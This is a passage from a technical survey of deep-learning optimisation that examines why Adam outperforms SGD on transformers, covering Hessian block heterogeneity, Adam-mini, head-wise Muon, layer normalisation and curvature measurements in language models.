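The cleanest test uses quadratic bowls with nine parameters in three blocks and no links between the blocks. Zhang and colleagues gave two bowls exactly the same nine eigenvalues, and so the same condition number of 5,000, but distributed them differently:

| Arrangement | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Largest condition number of a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
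| Heterogeneous | 1, 2, 3 | 99, 100, 101 | 4998, 4999, 5000 | 3 |
| Homogeneous | 1, 99, 4998 | 2, 100, 4999 | 3, 101, 5000 | 4,998 |

They ran gradient descent at its best constant learning rate and Adam at a tuned learning rate, both with exact gradients and without momentum. Adam was much faster on the heterogeneous bowl and about as fast as gradient descent on the homogeneous one. They found the same contrast on 100-parameter bowls with eigenvalues drawn from the measured spectra of GPT-2 and ResNet-18.

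Separate learning rates for the blocks explain the difference. On the heterogeneous bowl, rates of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.0002 cut every block's loss to below 1% within four steps. With a single rate, gradient descent needs about 5,800 steps. On the homogeneous bowl, separate rates hardly help, because the first block alone has a condition number of 4,998.

Gradient descent is equally slow on both bowls, though, because they have the same eigenvalues. The gap between Adam and gradient descent closes on the homogeneous bowl because Adam slows down. The test therefore shows that Adam can exploit heterogeneity, which is a little different from the paper's claim that heterogeneity hampers SGD. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (Zhang, 2026), a summary of a doctoral thesis, describes the result as Adam exploiting heterogeneity.

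### What the theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues also proved a result for quadratics whose Hessian consists of separate blocks. Let $\kappa$ be the condition number of the whole Hessian and $\kappa_l$ that of block $l$. For gradient descent, there are problems of this kind on which, at any constant learning rate, the remaining loss $L - L^*$ after one step satisfies

$$L_{t+1} - L^* \ge \left(1 - \frac{2}{\kappa+1}\right)^2 (L_t - L^*).$$

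For a simplified Adam, which has no momentum and keeps $\hat v$ fixed at its value from the first gradient, they proved that

$$L_{t+1} - L^* \le \max_l\left(1 - \frac{1}{r\,\kappa_l}\right)(L_t - L^*).$$

The number of steps therefore grows with the global condition number for gradient descent, but for Adam with the condition number of the worst block, multiplied by a factor $r$. (The 2024 paper omits the square in the first formula. That version cannot be right, because gradient descent at its best learning rate does better, and the thesis includes the square.)

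The factor $r$ depends on the starting point. Each parameter has a ratio, the size of its first gradient divided by the largest eigenvalue of its block. Dividing the largest of these ratios by the smallest and squaring the result gives $r$. If the sizes of the first gradients are proportional to the largest eigenvalues of their blocks, $r$ is 1 and Adam's step sizes fit the blocks perfectly. A single first-gradient entry close to zero makes $r$ large.

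For the heterogeneous bowl, $r$ was at most 1,000 in at least two thirds of 1,000 random starts. Zhang and colleagues take the largest $\kappa_l$ to be about 1, compare 1,000 with 5,000, and conclude that Adam could be about five times faster. But the block with eigenvalues 1, 2 and 3 has a condition number of 3, so the product of $r$ and the largest $\kappa_l$ can reach 3,000.

The constants in the two formulas matter as well. Gradient descent needs about 5,800 steps to cut the loss to 1%. Adam's bound guarantees the same reduction within about 4,600 steps if the product is 1,000, but within about 13,800 if it is 3,000. So the theorem does not prove that Adam is faster on this example, although it was faster in the simulation.

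The bound also weakens quickly as the number of parameters grows, because among many gradient entries some are almost certain to be tiny. If the entries behave like draws from a normal distribution, $r$ is already several million for 1,000 parameters. For a real transformer, the theorem is mainly useful for identifying which condition numbers matter.

Adam's preconditioner is also less helpful inside a block. On the heterogeneous bowl, it raised the condition number of each block by a factor of about 7 to 19. Each block's eigenvectors don't line up with individual parameters, so a separate learning rate for every parameter distorts the block. All of Adam's gain came from the differences between blocks. In the thesis, Zhang adds that Adam does worse than gradient descent on random quadratics with dense Hessians, and that its rescaling helps more as the Hessian gets closer to diagonal.

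Zhang and colleagues had to keep $\hat v$ fixed in the proof because ordinary Adam with a constant learning rate approaches the minimum of a quadratic quickly but then cycles around it instead of converging.

### Gradient noise as a rival explanation

An older explanation for Adam's advantage is the noise in mini-batch gradients. On language tasks this noise seems to have heavy tails, meaning that a batch occasionally gives a gradient far from the average. Suppose a parameter's gradient is usually about 1, and one batch gives 100. SGD then moves the parameter 100 times as far as usual. Adam with no momentum and a decay rate of 0.999 moves it about 30 times as far, because the outlier also increases $\hat v$. The larger $\hat v$ then shortens Adam's steps for some time.

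If noise caused the gap, removing it should close the gap. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues tested this in 2023 by increasing the batch size up to the entire training set. Adam improved more than SGD as the batches grew, so the gap persisted. Three members of the team had already argued against the noise explanation in a 2021 workshop paper, *Heavy-tailed noise does not explain the gap between SGD and Adam on transformers*. With very large batches, Adam behaved much like sign descent with momentum, which moves every parameter by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its averaged gradient.

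The noisy quadratic model from the previous section gives the same prediction, because a better preconditioner helps more as batches grow. The gap also appears in the nine-parameter bowls, which have no noise. Heavy-tailed noise may still make SGD less reliable with small batches, but it cannot be the main cause of the gap.

### Rare words and attention

In 2024 Kunstner and colleagues proposed a different cause, the imbalance between common and rare tokens in text. Gradient descent lowers the loss quickly on common tokens and slowly on rare ones, while Adam and sign descent make more even progress. The researchers reproduced Adam's advantage in CNNs for images and in linear models by making some classes much rarer than others.

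This account is compatible with block heterogeneity, and Zhang treats it as one of its sources. For the output layer, which gives each token a score, the Hessian block for token $c$ is

$$H_{cc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_{n,c}\,(1 - p_{n,c})\; x_n x_n^\top,$$

where $x_n$ is the list of features entering the layer for example $n$, and $p_{n,c}$ is the probability that the model gives to token $c$. Take a vocabulary of 256 tokens whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the second most common token appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The most common token then makes up 16% of the text and the rarest 0.06%.

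An untrained model gives every token a probability of about 1/256, so the factor $p(1-p)$ is about the same for all of them. Once the model has learned the token frequencies, the factor is about 0.137 for the most common token and 0.0006 for the rarest. If the features are similar for all tokens, the curvature of the most common token's block is then more than 200 times that of the rarest token's block.

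Zhang measured this in a small transformer with 256 tokens and data of this kind. The blocks of the output layer were alike at the start, but during training their sizes came to depend on how common each token was. In the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, the blocks differed from the start. A token's embedding affects the loss only on examples that contain the token, so its average curvature depends on the token's frequency even before training.

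Slow progress on rare tokens matters because together they make up much of the text. If a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens follows Zipf's law, the tokens outside the 1,000 most common account for about a third of the text. The flat directions of the output layer therefore contain a large share of the loss, as the quadratic explanation of slow training requires.

Zhang cites work by Ormaniec and colleagues that attributes part of the heterogeneity in the attention matrices to softmax, the function that turns scores into positive weights adding up to 1. Something else in the architecture must also contribute, because class imbalance and softmax do not explain every case. ViT-base had the largest distances of all on ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are of roughly similar size. MLP-Mixer was heterogeneous before training even though it has no attention, and so no attention softmax.

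### Whether the Hessian falls into blocks

The theorem assumes that the blocks do not interact. Zhang and colleagues support this assumption partly with a 2004 technical report by Ronan Collobert, who found that the Hessian of a small network was nearly block-diagonal, with its large entries in square blocks along the diagonal. In 2024 they explained this by pointing out that the entries between blocks contain the factor $p(1-p)$, which approaches zero as the network becomes confident. But the entries inside the blocks contain the same factor, so confidence shrinks both and cannot by itself make the blocks stand out.

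In the thesis, Zhang replaces this with an argument about matrix multiplication. In a layer that computes $y = Wx$, each output $y_i$ depends only on row $i$ of $W$, so weights in the same row interact directly, while weights in different rows interact only through later layers. Zhang and colleagues analysed a network with one hidden layer, random weights and random inputs. They proved that the squared size of the Hessian block linking two hidden rows is smaller than that of a row's own block by a factor of order $C$, the number of classes. For two output rows, the factor is of order $C^2$.

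These blocks are much smaller than those in the 2024 measurements, which covered whole weight matrices. In a transformer, Zhang found one block per row in most matrices, but one per head in the query and key matrices. A head is one of several attention computations that a layer runs in parallel. In small fully connected networks, links between layers were visible at the start of training and then faded. Zhang argues that they shrink in proportion to the remaining loss.

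Granziol and Juarev reached a very different conclusion about larger language models. They treated each of the 28 layers of Qwen-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, as one block. They multiplied the Hessian by a random vector $v$, then by a copy of $v$ set to zero outside one layer, and compared the two results within that layer. If the layers did not interact, the results would be identical. The average relative error was 0.94, and the cosine similarity was 0.31.

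For a random vector, the squared relative error estimates the share of the result that comes from other layers, which here is almost 90%. That share is spread over 27 layers, so a layer's own block is still about three and a half times as large, in squared size, as the average block linking it to one other layer. A picture of this Hessian could therefore show a clear diagonal even though the fainter blocks off the diagonal outweigh it in total.

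They repeated the test on a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model, after further training on a coding dataset. The relative error was 1.21 and the cosine 0.004, which they take as a sign of even stronger links between layers. These two numbers are hard to reconcile. Together they imply that the layer's own part was about 0.7 times as long as the full result. With a random vector, the own part should be unrelated to the rest, so the cosine should also have been about 0.7. Noise in the gradient differences would produce a cosine near zero, and it would matter more here because the measured differences were almost 20 times smaller than for Qwen. The Qwen result doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence.

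The third piece of evidence is a 2025 experiment, reported by Zhang, in which Abreu and colleagues trained language models with the full Gauss-Newton matrix as a preconditioner, and again with a version that ignores all links between layers. The layer-wise version did almost as well.

These results can all be true, because a block approximation can be poor for predicting $Hv$ and still good for choosing step sizes. Take two parameters, each its own block, with the Hessian

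$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 5 \\ 5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For a random vector, the second entry of $Hv$ is $5v_1 + v_2$, and the block approximation keeps only $v_2$. Its typical error is 98%, as large as in the Qwen test, but the off-diagonal 5 dominates that row only because the flat parameter's own curvature is just 1. Dividing each parameter's gradient by its own curvature, 100 or 1, still reduces the condition number from 134 to 3. At the best constant learning rate, this cuts the number of steps needed to reduce the optimisation error to 1% of its initial value from about 310 to 7.

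The experiments also used different matrices. Granziol and Juarev used the whole Hessian, including the term $E$ that produces the negative eigenvalues, which are large even in a model with 120 billion parameters. Abreu and colleagues used only the Gauss-Newton term, $G$. If most of the coupling between layers is in $E$, a method based on $G$ loses little by ignoring that coupling. Repeating the Qwen test separately for $G$ and $E$ would show whether this is the case.

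Zhang's argument that the links fade with the loss is also incomplete. In the two-weight network, at the perfect fit $(1, 1)$, the Hessian entry linking the two layers equals 1, the same as both diagonal entries. Training to zero loss removes $E$ but leaves the links in $G$, so something else, such as the size of the matrices, has to keep those small. For large transformers, the evidence shows at most that different blocks need different step sizes. The theorem assumes that layers don't interact, which is probably false for these models.

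### One learning rate per row or head

If Adam's benefit comes from differences between blocks, it should not need a separate learning rate for every parameter. Zhang and colleagues, including Diederik Kingma, one of Adam's inventors, used this idea to design Adam-mini. It divides the query and key matrices by head and the other matrices by row, and it keeps one value of $v$ for each group $b$:

$$v_b \leftarrow \beta_2\, v_b + (1-\beta_2)\,\mathrm{mean}(g_b^2).$$

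Here $g_b$ is the gradient of the group, and every parameter in the group shares the learning rate $\eta/\sqrt{v_b}$. If the first gradient of a two-parameter group is $(3, 4)$, Adam rescales it to $(1, 1)$, which changes its direction, while Adam-mini rescales it to about $(0.85, 1.13)$ and keeps the direction.

Adam stores two extra numbers per parameter, which take up about 104 gigabytes for a model with 13 billion parameters. Adam-mini removes almost all of the second set, saving about half of this memory. On language models with 39 million to 1 billion parameters, its loss stayed close to AdamW's. Zhang also cites a 2025 benchmark by Wen and colleagues at Stanford, who found that Adam-mini closely follows AdamW and sometimes does better.

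These results show that a learning rate for each row or head is enough. The 2024 measurements suggest that SGD fails because of differences between whole weight matrices, but these results don't confirm that. A useful test would be SGD with one tuned learning rate per weight matrix. If differences between matrices are the main cause, this should close most of the gap with Adam.

### Muon and attention heads

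Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, rescales a whole matrix at once. Let $M$ be a running average of the gradient of a weight matrix $W$. The update is

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,(MM^\top)^{-1/2}M = W - \eta\,M(M^\top M)^{-1/2}.$$

For $M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$, the step is $\eta$ times the identity matrix, so the weak direction moves as far as the strong one. The second form of the formula multiplies every row of $M$ by the same matrix, $(M^\top M)^{-1/2}$. Zhang points out that this amounts to a preconditioner with one block per row, which matches the block structure of the Hessian. But all the blocks are identical, so Muon cannot adapt to differences in curvature between rows or heads.

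Applying Muon to each head separately partly removes this limitation. Suppose two heads have one row each, with averaged gradients $(10, 0)$ and $(0.1, 0)$. Ordinary Muon moves the first head by about $\eta$ and the second by about $0.01\eta$, because it divides both rows by the same singular value, which comes almost entirely from the large gradient. Head-wise Muon moves both by $\eta$.

Splitting also increases the combined step's largest stretching factor (its largest singular value), from 1 to 1.41 in this example, so the step may need a lower learning rate. *When and Why Grouping Attention Heads Accelerates Muon Optimization* (2026) states more generally that grouping heads speeds up Muon when the gain from rescaling each group separately outweighs the increase in the norm of the step.

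Two large Chinese models use the head-wise version of Muon. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes applying it to the query and key weights of a model with 552 billion parameters, not counting a separate lookup memory. The paper justifies this by differences between heads, citing Zhang's work, and reports better results than with ordinary Muon but gives no figures. Kimi's launch post for Kimi K3 (2026), a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, describes "Per-Head Muon" as a way of optimising heads independently "for more adaptive learning at scale". The post makes no argument about the Hessian and doesn't compare the method with ordinary Muon.

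Adoption by developers with so much at stake is a good sign that the method works at scale. It is weaker evidence for the Hessian explanation, because the fact that heads compute separately is also a reason to split by head. Zhang quotes a Kimi K3 contributor, Jianlin Su, who gave that reason. Kimi's adoption is also not entirely independent of Zhang's work, since Su mentored Zhang during an internship at Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi. The thesis shows that each head forms its own block but gives no figures for how much the heads' spectra differ.

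According to Zhang, Muon also suits the embedding and output layers poorly because it treats every token alike, although common and rare tokens have very different curvature. For these layers, DeepSeek's developers instead alternately rescale the rows and columns of the averaged gradient until each has about the same typical size. Each row belongs to one token or group of tokens, so rare tokens get steps of a similar size to common ones. The developers chose this method mainly to save memory, because Adam would have needed a second stored number for every entry of very large tables, but they also found that it did better than Adam.

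### The open question about CNNs

The explanation is least complete for CNNs, where Adam has no advantage over SGD. In the 2024 measurements, all the blocks of a CNN's Hessian had similar spectra, which would explain this. But Zhang has not checked whether a CNN's Hessian is nearly block-diagonal. The block structure becomes clear only in large weight matrices, and those of CNNs are usually much smaller than those of transformers, so a proper check would need a much larger CNN and too much computation.

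Zhang therefore leaves the question open. CNN Hessians may have blocks that are too similar for Adam to help, or they may have no block structure and be too dense for a diagonal preconditioner to help. Kunstner and colleagues' experiments on imbalanced image data favour the first explanation, at least for the CNNs they trained, because Adam gained an advantage once some classes became rare. That would be surprising if the Hessian were too dense for it.

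## How far the findings carry to layer normalisation and large language models

Most of the spectra in the earlier sections come from image classifiers with BN, trained with many passes over a small set of images. Large language models use layer normalisation or a close variant, and developers train them with AdamW, usually in a single pass over as many as trillions of tokens. They predict the next token, so they have thousands of classes instead of ten. Their training loss also stays well above zero. Any of these differences could change the spectrum.

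### Layer normalisation leaves a shared mean in place

BN computes the mean and variance of each feature over the batch. Layer normalisation computes them over all the features of a single example, which in a language model is usually one position in the text. Its result does not depend on the rest of the batch, and the computation is the same during and after training.

Suppose two examples have the features (11, −9, 4, −6) and (9, −11, 6, −4). BN subtracts the feature means, 10, −10, 5 and −5, which leaves (1, 1, −1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1, 1) before rescaling. The two examples were almost parallel and now point in opposite directions. Each example's features already average zero, so layer normalisation only rescales the two vectors, and the cosine of the angle between them stays at 0.97.

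Papyan argued that BN shrinks the outliers because it removes the component all classes share. Layer normalisation can leave that component almost untouched, so the argument does not carry over. The argument applies even less to RMSNorm, a common variant in language models that rescales the features without subtracting any mean.

Karakida and colleagues proved a matching result for very wide networks with random weights. BN in the last layer shrinks the largest eigenvalue because it subtracts each output's average over the examples. Layer normalisation instead subtracts each example's average over the outputs, and the largest eigenvalue still grows in proportion to the width, so doubling the width would halve the largest stable learning rate. The theorem needs more than two outputs, because normalisation always turns exactly two into 1 and −1, and the gradient vanishes. It is only a rough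 guide to language models, because it assumes that layer normalisation acts on the final outputs, which language models normally leave unnormalised.

### Outliers under different normalisers

The measurements in *Is Batch Norm unique?* agree with the theory about layer normalisation but not with the mean-subtraction account as a whole. The spectra come from the 26-layer network without shortcuts on CIFAR-10, and the accuracies below come from a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

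| Normaliser | Mean it subtracts | Outliers during training | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | suppressed | 71.3% |
| BN | each feature's, over the batch | suppressed | 76.3% |
| Layer normalisation | each example's, after the weights | remained | 66.6% |
| Layer mean, batch variance | each example's, after the weights | suppressed | 74.8% |
| PreLayerNorm | each example's, before the weights | suppressed | 75.1% |

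BN started with a wide spectrum, which by itself would require the lowest learning rate, but its largest eigenvalue fell quickly. Layer normalisation had a narrow spectrum with many outliers after 50 steps. The fourth row shows that a network can lose its outliers without subtracting a batch mean. The first row is even harder to reconcile with the hypothesis of Ghorbani and colleagues, since the network without any normaliser also had no large outliers but trained worse than the one with BN.

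The paper proposes PreLayerNorm, which subtracts the mean before the weights are applied. This has more effect than subtracting it afterwards. Random weights tend to mix the features so that their average is already close to zero, so subtracting the mean at that point changes little.

Many transformers apply layer normalisation at the entrance to each block, just before the next weights, so the poor result for layer normalisation after the weights may not hold for them. It is also in doubt because transformers have shortcut connections, and in the version of the 26-layer network with shortcuts, the spectra looked similar under all the normalisers.

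The paper has no transformer spectra, but it compares transformers on LM1B by perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Perplexity was 59.2 without normalisation, 38.3 with layer normalisation and 38.0 with PreLayerNorm. Layer normalisation helps transformers a great deal, but PreLayerNorm, which suppressed outliers in the image network, improved on it by less than 1%. One would expect a larger gain if outliers were the main obstacle in transformers too.

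Ghorbani, Yao and their colleagues made their unnormalised networks by removing BN from ordinary designs, so the spectra may reflect a damaged network more than the absence of normalisation. A good test of the effect of normalisation itself would be networks designed to train without it, such as NF-ResNets, which standardise the weights instead of the features, or a 2025 transformer design that replaces each normalisation layer with a scaled tanh function.

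### Critical sharpness

Measuring even the largest eigenvalue of a big language model is awkward. Power iteration and Lanczos need many Hessian-vector products, and the fast attention code that developers use often has no second derivatives. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, therefore ask a simpler question: how far can the optimiser move along its own update direction $\Delta\theta$ before the loss rises? They define the critical learning rate and the critical sharpness as

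$$\eta_c = \inf\{\eta > 0 : L(\theta - \eta\,\Delta\theta) > L(\theta)\}, \qquad \lambda_c = \frac{2}{\eta_c}.$$

A line search finds $\eta_c$ using only forward passes, which compute the loss but no gradients. If the true value is 0.0013 and the first guess is 0.001, the loss is lower at the first guess, so the search doubles the rate to 0.002, where the loss is higher. It then halves the interval repeatedly, trying 0.0015, 0.00125, 0.001375 and 0.0013125. After these six passes the ends of the interval differ by less than one part in 16, and the search stops. The midpoint gives a critical sharpness of 1,561, against a true value of 1,538. The search usually takes five or six passes, because the previous step's answer is a good first guess.

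If the loss is close to a quadratic along the update, the critical sharpness is approximately

$$\lambda_c \approx \frac{\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta}{\Delta\theta^\top \nabla L} = \sum_i s_i\lambda_i \le \lambda_1.$$

The equality holds for plain gradient descent, where $s_i$ is again the share of the gradient's squared length along eigenvector $i$. If the eigenvalues are 100 and 1, the critical sharpness is 99 when 99% of the gradient's squared length lies along the steep direction, but only 10.9 when 10% does. The critical sharpness can therefore rise because the gradient turns, even if the Hessian stays the same. For Adam, a similar formula holds approximately with the preconditioned Hessian.

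In one of the tests, a small image classifier was trained with full batches. Its $\lambda_1$ rose steadily to the stability threshold, while the critical sharpness stayed almost constant and then jumped, probably because the gradient aligned with the direction of highest curvature only when the weights began to oscillate along it. The two measures rose together with smaller batches, which are more relevant to language models.

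Weight decay shifts the threshold slightly. If $\gamma$ is its strength, each step of gradient descent multiplies the component along the top eigenvector by $1 - \eta\gamma - \eta\lambda_1$, so the threshold is $2/\eta - \gamma$. For AdamW it is

$$\left(\frac{2}{\eta} - \gamma\right)\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}.$$

With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and no weight decay, this is the familiar $38/\eta$. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 0.1 lowers it from 38,000 to 37,998, so the correction rarely matters in practice.

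### Sharpness in models of up to 7 billion parameters

Kalra and colleagues first checked the critical sharpness on a transformer with about 100 million parameters, small enough that they could also compute the preconditioned sharpness. They trained it on web text with AdamW and roughly a million tokens per step. The preconditioned sharpness fell during warmup, stayed at the threshold while the learning rate was constant, and rose when the rate decayed. The critical sharpness followed the same pattern at slightly lower values.

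They then measured the critical sharpness in saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers pretrained it on 4 trillion tokens, then trained it on a further 50 billion from a more specialised mix, a stage they call mid-training. The critical sharpness dropped early in pretraining and then rose through the rest of both stages. This appears to be the largest model in which anyone has followed progressive sharpening through training. The rise also suggests that the exception reported for LM1B transformers is a feature of that setup rather than of language models in general.

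However, the learning rate fell throughout both stages after warmup, so the threshold kept rising. The curve shows that curvature along the updates grew when smaller steps allowed it to, as in the small networks whose learning rate Cohen and colleagues cut, but it can't show whether OLMo-2 stayed at the threshold. The measurement was also approximate, because Kalra and colleagues used batches about 60 times smaller than those in the original training and had to rebuild Adam's running averages over 100 steps without the original ones.

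### Choosing a fine-tuning mix

The same line search can measure whether training on one kind of data damages performance on another. Kalra and colleagues computed the update from a mixture of mathematical text and ordinary pretraining text, then measured how far the model could move along it before the loss on another task rose. They call this measure relative critical sharpness.

When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the relative sharpness for pretraining text was about ten times that for the other tasks, so even a small step would make the model worse at ordinary text. Adding pretraining text lowered this sharpness. With almost no mathematics in the mixture, the mathematical tasks had the highest sharpness. The sharpness curves crossed at about 70% pretraining text, and this mixture allowed the largest learning rate that was safe for every task.

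To test this prediction, they trained OLMo-2 7B for a further billion tokens at many combinations of mixture and learning rate. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were highest with little pretraining text and a high learning rate, but those settings lowered scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The best compromise was about 60% pretraining text and a learning rate of 0.00003. That is close to the predicted 70%, though the result comes from one model and one kind of specialised data. The experiment is about forgetting and provides no evidence that curvature limits training speed.

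### A detailed spectrum of a small language model

*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* has the most detailed language-model spectra, for a transformer with 150 million parameters, or 168 million counting the layers that convert between tokens and vectors. The researchers trained it with Adam on 3 billion tokens, using batches of 1, 64 or 1,024 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and ran 1,200 Lanczos steps at each checkpoint. As a rule of thumb, $m$ steps resolve eigenvalues down to about $\lambda_1/m^2$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue, so 1,200 steps should resolve eigenvalues over a million times smaller than $\lambda_1$.

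The pattern of one outlier per class survived in a changed form. For batches of 1 and 64 sequences, the spectrum had about as many large outliers as there were tokens in the vocabulary (8,192), and their eigenvectors lay mostly in the output layer. At 1,024 sequences these outliers disappeared. The researchers suggest that Adam's rescaling cancels this part of the curvature with large batches but corrects only its square root with small ones. This supports the view that preconditioning helps more as batches grow.

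Papyan's finer pattern is less useful at this scale. He predicts roughly $C^2$ further eigenvalues for $C$ classes, which is 67 million for 8,192 tokens, or 40% of the model's parameter count. He also assumes that every class has the same number of examples, but some tokens are thousands of times as common as others.

Beyond the head, the eigenvalues followed a power law. For the Gauss-Newton term, the $i$-th eigenvalue was roughly proportional to $1/i^{0.96}$, so the ten-millionth was about nine times smaller than the millionth. Adam's rescaling and the batch size changed the height of this tail but not its shape. The noisy quadratic model of Zhang, Li and colleagues assumes a spectrum proportional to $1/i$, and that assumption therefore suits this transformer well.

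Power laws also appear in the Hessian spectra of networks other than language models. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning*, reported them in well-trained networks and explained them with a maximum-entropy argument from statistical physics. According to Granziol and Juarev, Tang and colleagues extended the finding in 2025 from CNNs to language models with fewer than a billion parameters.

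### Where the remaining loss lies

Outliers slow training much only if the flat directions contain a good deal of the loss, and the spectrum alone cannot show whether they do. On a quadratic, direction $i$ accounts for $g_i^2/(2\lambda_i)$ of the remaining loss, where $g_i$ is the gradient's component along it. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* estimates these amounts at the end of training, after Adam's rescaling.

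In the part of the tail they could resolve, the remaining loss per direction fell very slowly, roughly as $1/i^{0.1}$ to $1/i^{0.2}$ for the Gauss-Newton term. At that rate, the directions ranked from one million to ten million together account for six to eight times as much loss as those ranked from 100,000 to one million. The loss left at the end of training is therefore spread over an enormous number of flat directions. Ghorbani and colleagues had to guess at this for their image classifier, and for one small language model it is now close to a measured fact. (The full Hessian gives a steeper fall, but the flatter group still accounts for more of the loss.)

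The calculation relies on the quadratic approximation, which was good late in training and poor early on. The researchers replaced the loss at a checkpoint with a quadratic built from the Gauss-Newton term and continued training on that. With batches of 64 sequences, a quadratic built 60% of the way through training predicted the fall in the true loss to within 10% for only the next 0.3% of training, while one built at 90% did so for the next 8.4%. These runs used a decaying learning rate, and the match was very poor with a constant one.

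### Large negative eigenvalues

In small networks on CIFAR-10, negative eigenvalues had almost vanished by the end of training, but Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, found them throughout pretraining in language models of up to 787 million parameters. On a quadratic, gradient descent multiplies the error along a direction with eigenvalue $-|\lambda|$ by $1 + \eta|\lambda|$ at every step, so the error grows at any learning rate. If $\eta|\lambda|$ is 0.01, it grows about 21,000-fold in 1,000 steps. The real models trained stably, so the quadratic approximation fails here, and lowering the learning rate cannot fix this.

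The size of the negative eigenvalues relative to the positive ones varies between studies. Cai and colleagues found that the most negative eigenvalue was smaller in magnitude than the largest positive one. In the 150-million-parameter model, after Adam's rescaling, the two were about equal in magnitude with batches of 64 sequences, but the negative eigenvalues were much larger with batches of 1,024. Their eigenvectors lay almost entirely in the first weight matrix of each fully connected part of the transformer. The researchers suspect that neurons that are almost never active cause these large negative eigenvalues. The gradients of such neurons are close to zero, which makes Adam's running average $\hat v$ small, so dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ greatly magnifies any remaining curvature.

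Negative eigenvalues come from the remainder term $E$ in the Gauss-Newton split, and $E$ shrinks as a network fits its examples. A model trained on new text in a single pass never fits it perfectly, so the split predicts that negative eigenvalues will persist. The ImageNet spectra of Ghorbani and colleagues, which had a large negative part, were a better guide to language models than the CIFAR-10 spectra.

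### The stability threshold at small batch sizes

Cai and colleagues also tested whether pretraining operates close to the stability threshold. At each checkpoint they removed the effect of negative curvature and simulated training on the local quadratic at several learning rates to see which made it diverge. In one example, the simulation stayed stable at the actual learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times that rate. Most checkpoints gave similar results, but training was no longer close to the threshold when the learning rate had decayed far enough or the batches were too small.

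*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* disputes the last point because those simulations ran for at most 50 steps, which with small batches covers too little text for an instability to appear. The researchers instead simulated 10% of training and varied the learning rate and the batch size together. At all three batch sizes, most of training took place within a factor of two of the stability limit, although runs with a decaying learning rate moved away from it as the rate fell. With large batches, the learning rate set the limit, as in full-batch training. With small batches, the limit depended on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which suggests that it came from noise.

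Their objection is reasonable, but their own test has a weakness. When they froze Adam's running average, a few unusual sequences made nearly every simulation diverge until they removed the most extreme 1%. In both studies, large-batch pretraining runs near the threshold, so the warning about comparing spectra from runs with different learning rates applies to language models too.

### One spectrum at 120 billion parameters

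Granziol and Juarev estimated the Hessian spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, which is about 800 times larger. They found very large negative eigenvalues and concluded that the model had not memorised the text they used, a small collection of Wikipedia articles.

This estimate is far coarser than the one for the small model. They ran ten Lanczos steps, which by the same rule of thumb resolve eigenvalues only down to about a hundredth of the largest, and a narrower range when there are large eigenvalues of both signs. Ten spikes could not show a head of thousands of outliers or a power-law tail. They used sequences of only 64 tokens, much less context than the model would normally have, so its loss and curvature may have been unusual. They also did not know the model's training data, and call the plot "only indicative".

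Their tests on smaller models give more reason to trust the method. In a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, using 30 times as much text barely changed the spectrum. But the outliers were clear only when the step $\varepsilon$ in the gradient difference was between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 or 0.01, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. They used 0.0001, the lower end of that range, for the 120-billion-parameter model and did not report a similar check for it.

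### Experiments that remain undone at scale

Nobody appears to have measured how layer normalisation changes the spectrum of a large language model. The obvious experiment is to train the same model with layer normalisation, with the tanh replacement and with neither, tune the learning rate for each, and compare the preconditioned spectra at equal loss. The differences might be small, because the translation transformer of Gilmer and colleagues did as well without layer normalisation once they added warmup, clipping and smaller initial weights.

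The projected-step experiments of Song and colleagues have also not been repeated at this scale, because they would take too much memory and computation. With one steep direction per class, the 150-million-parameter model would have 8,192 of them, and the experiment would have to recompute them at every step. Storing 1,200 Lanczos vectors for this model already took 750 gigabytes, so storing 8,192 would take about five terabytes. Dang and colleagues came closest by changing the updates in the 768 sharpest directions of a language model, but they tested how much harm large batches do in those directions, not whether the model could learn without them.
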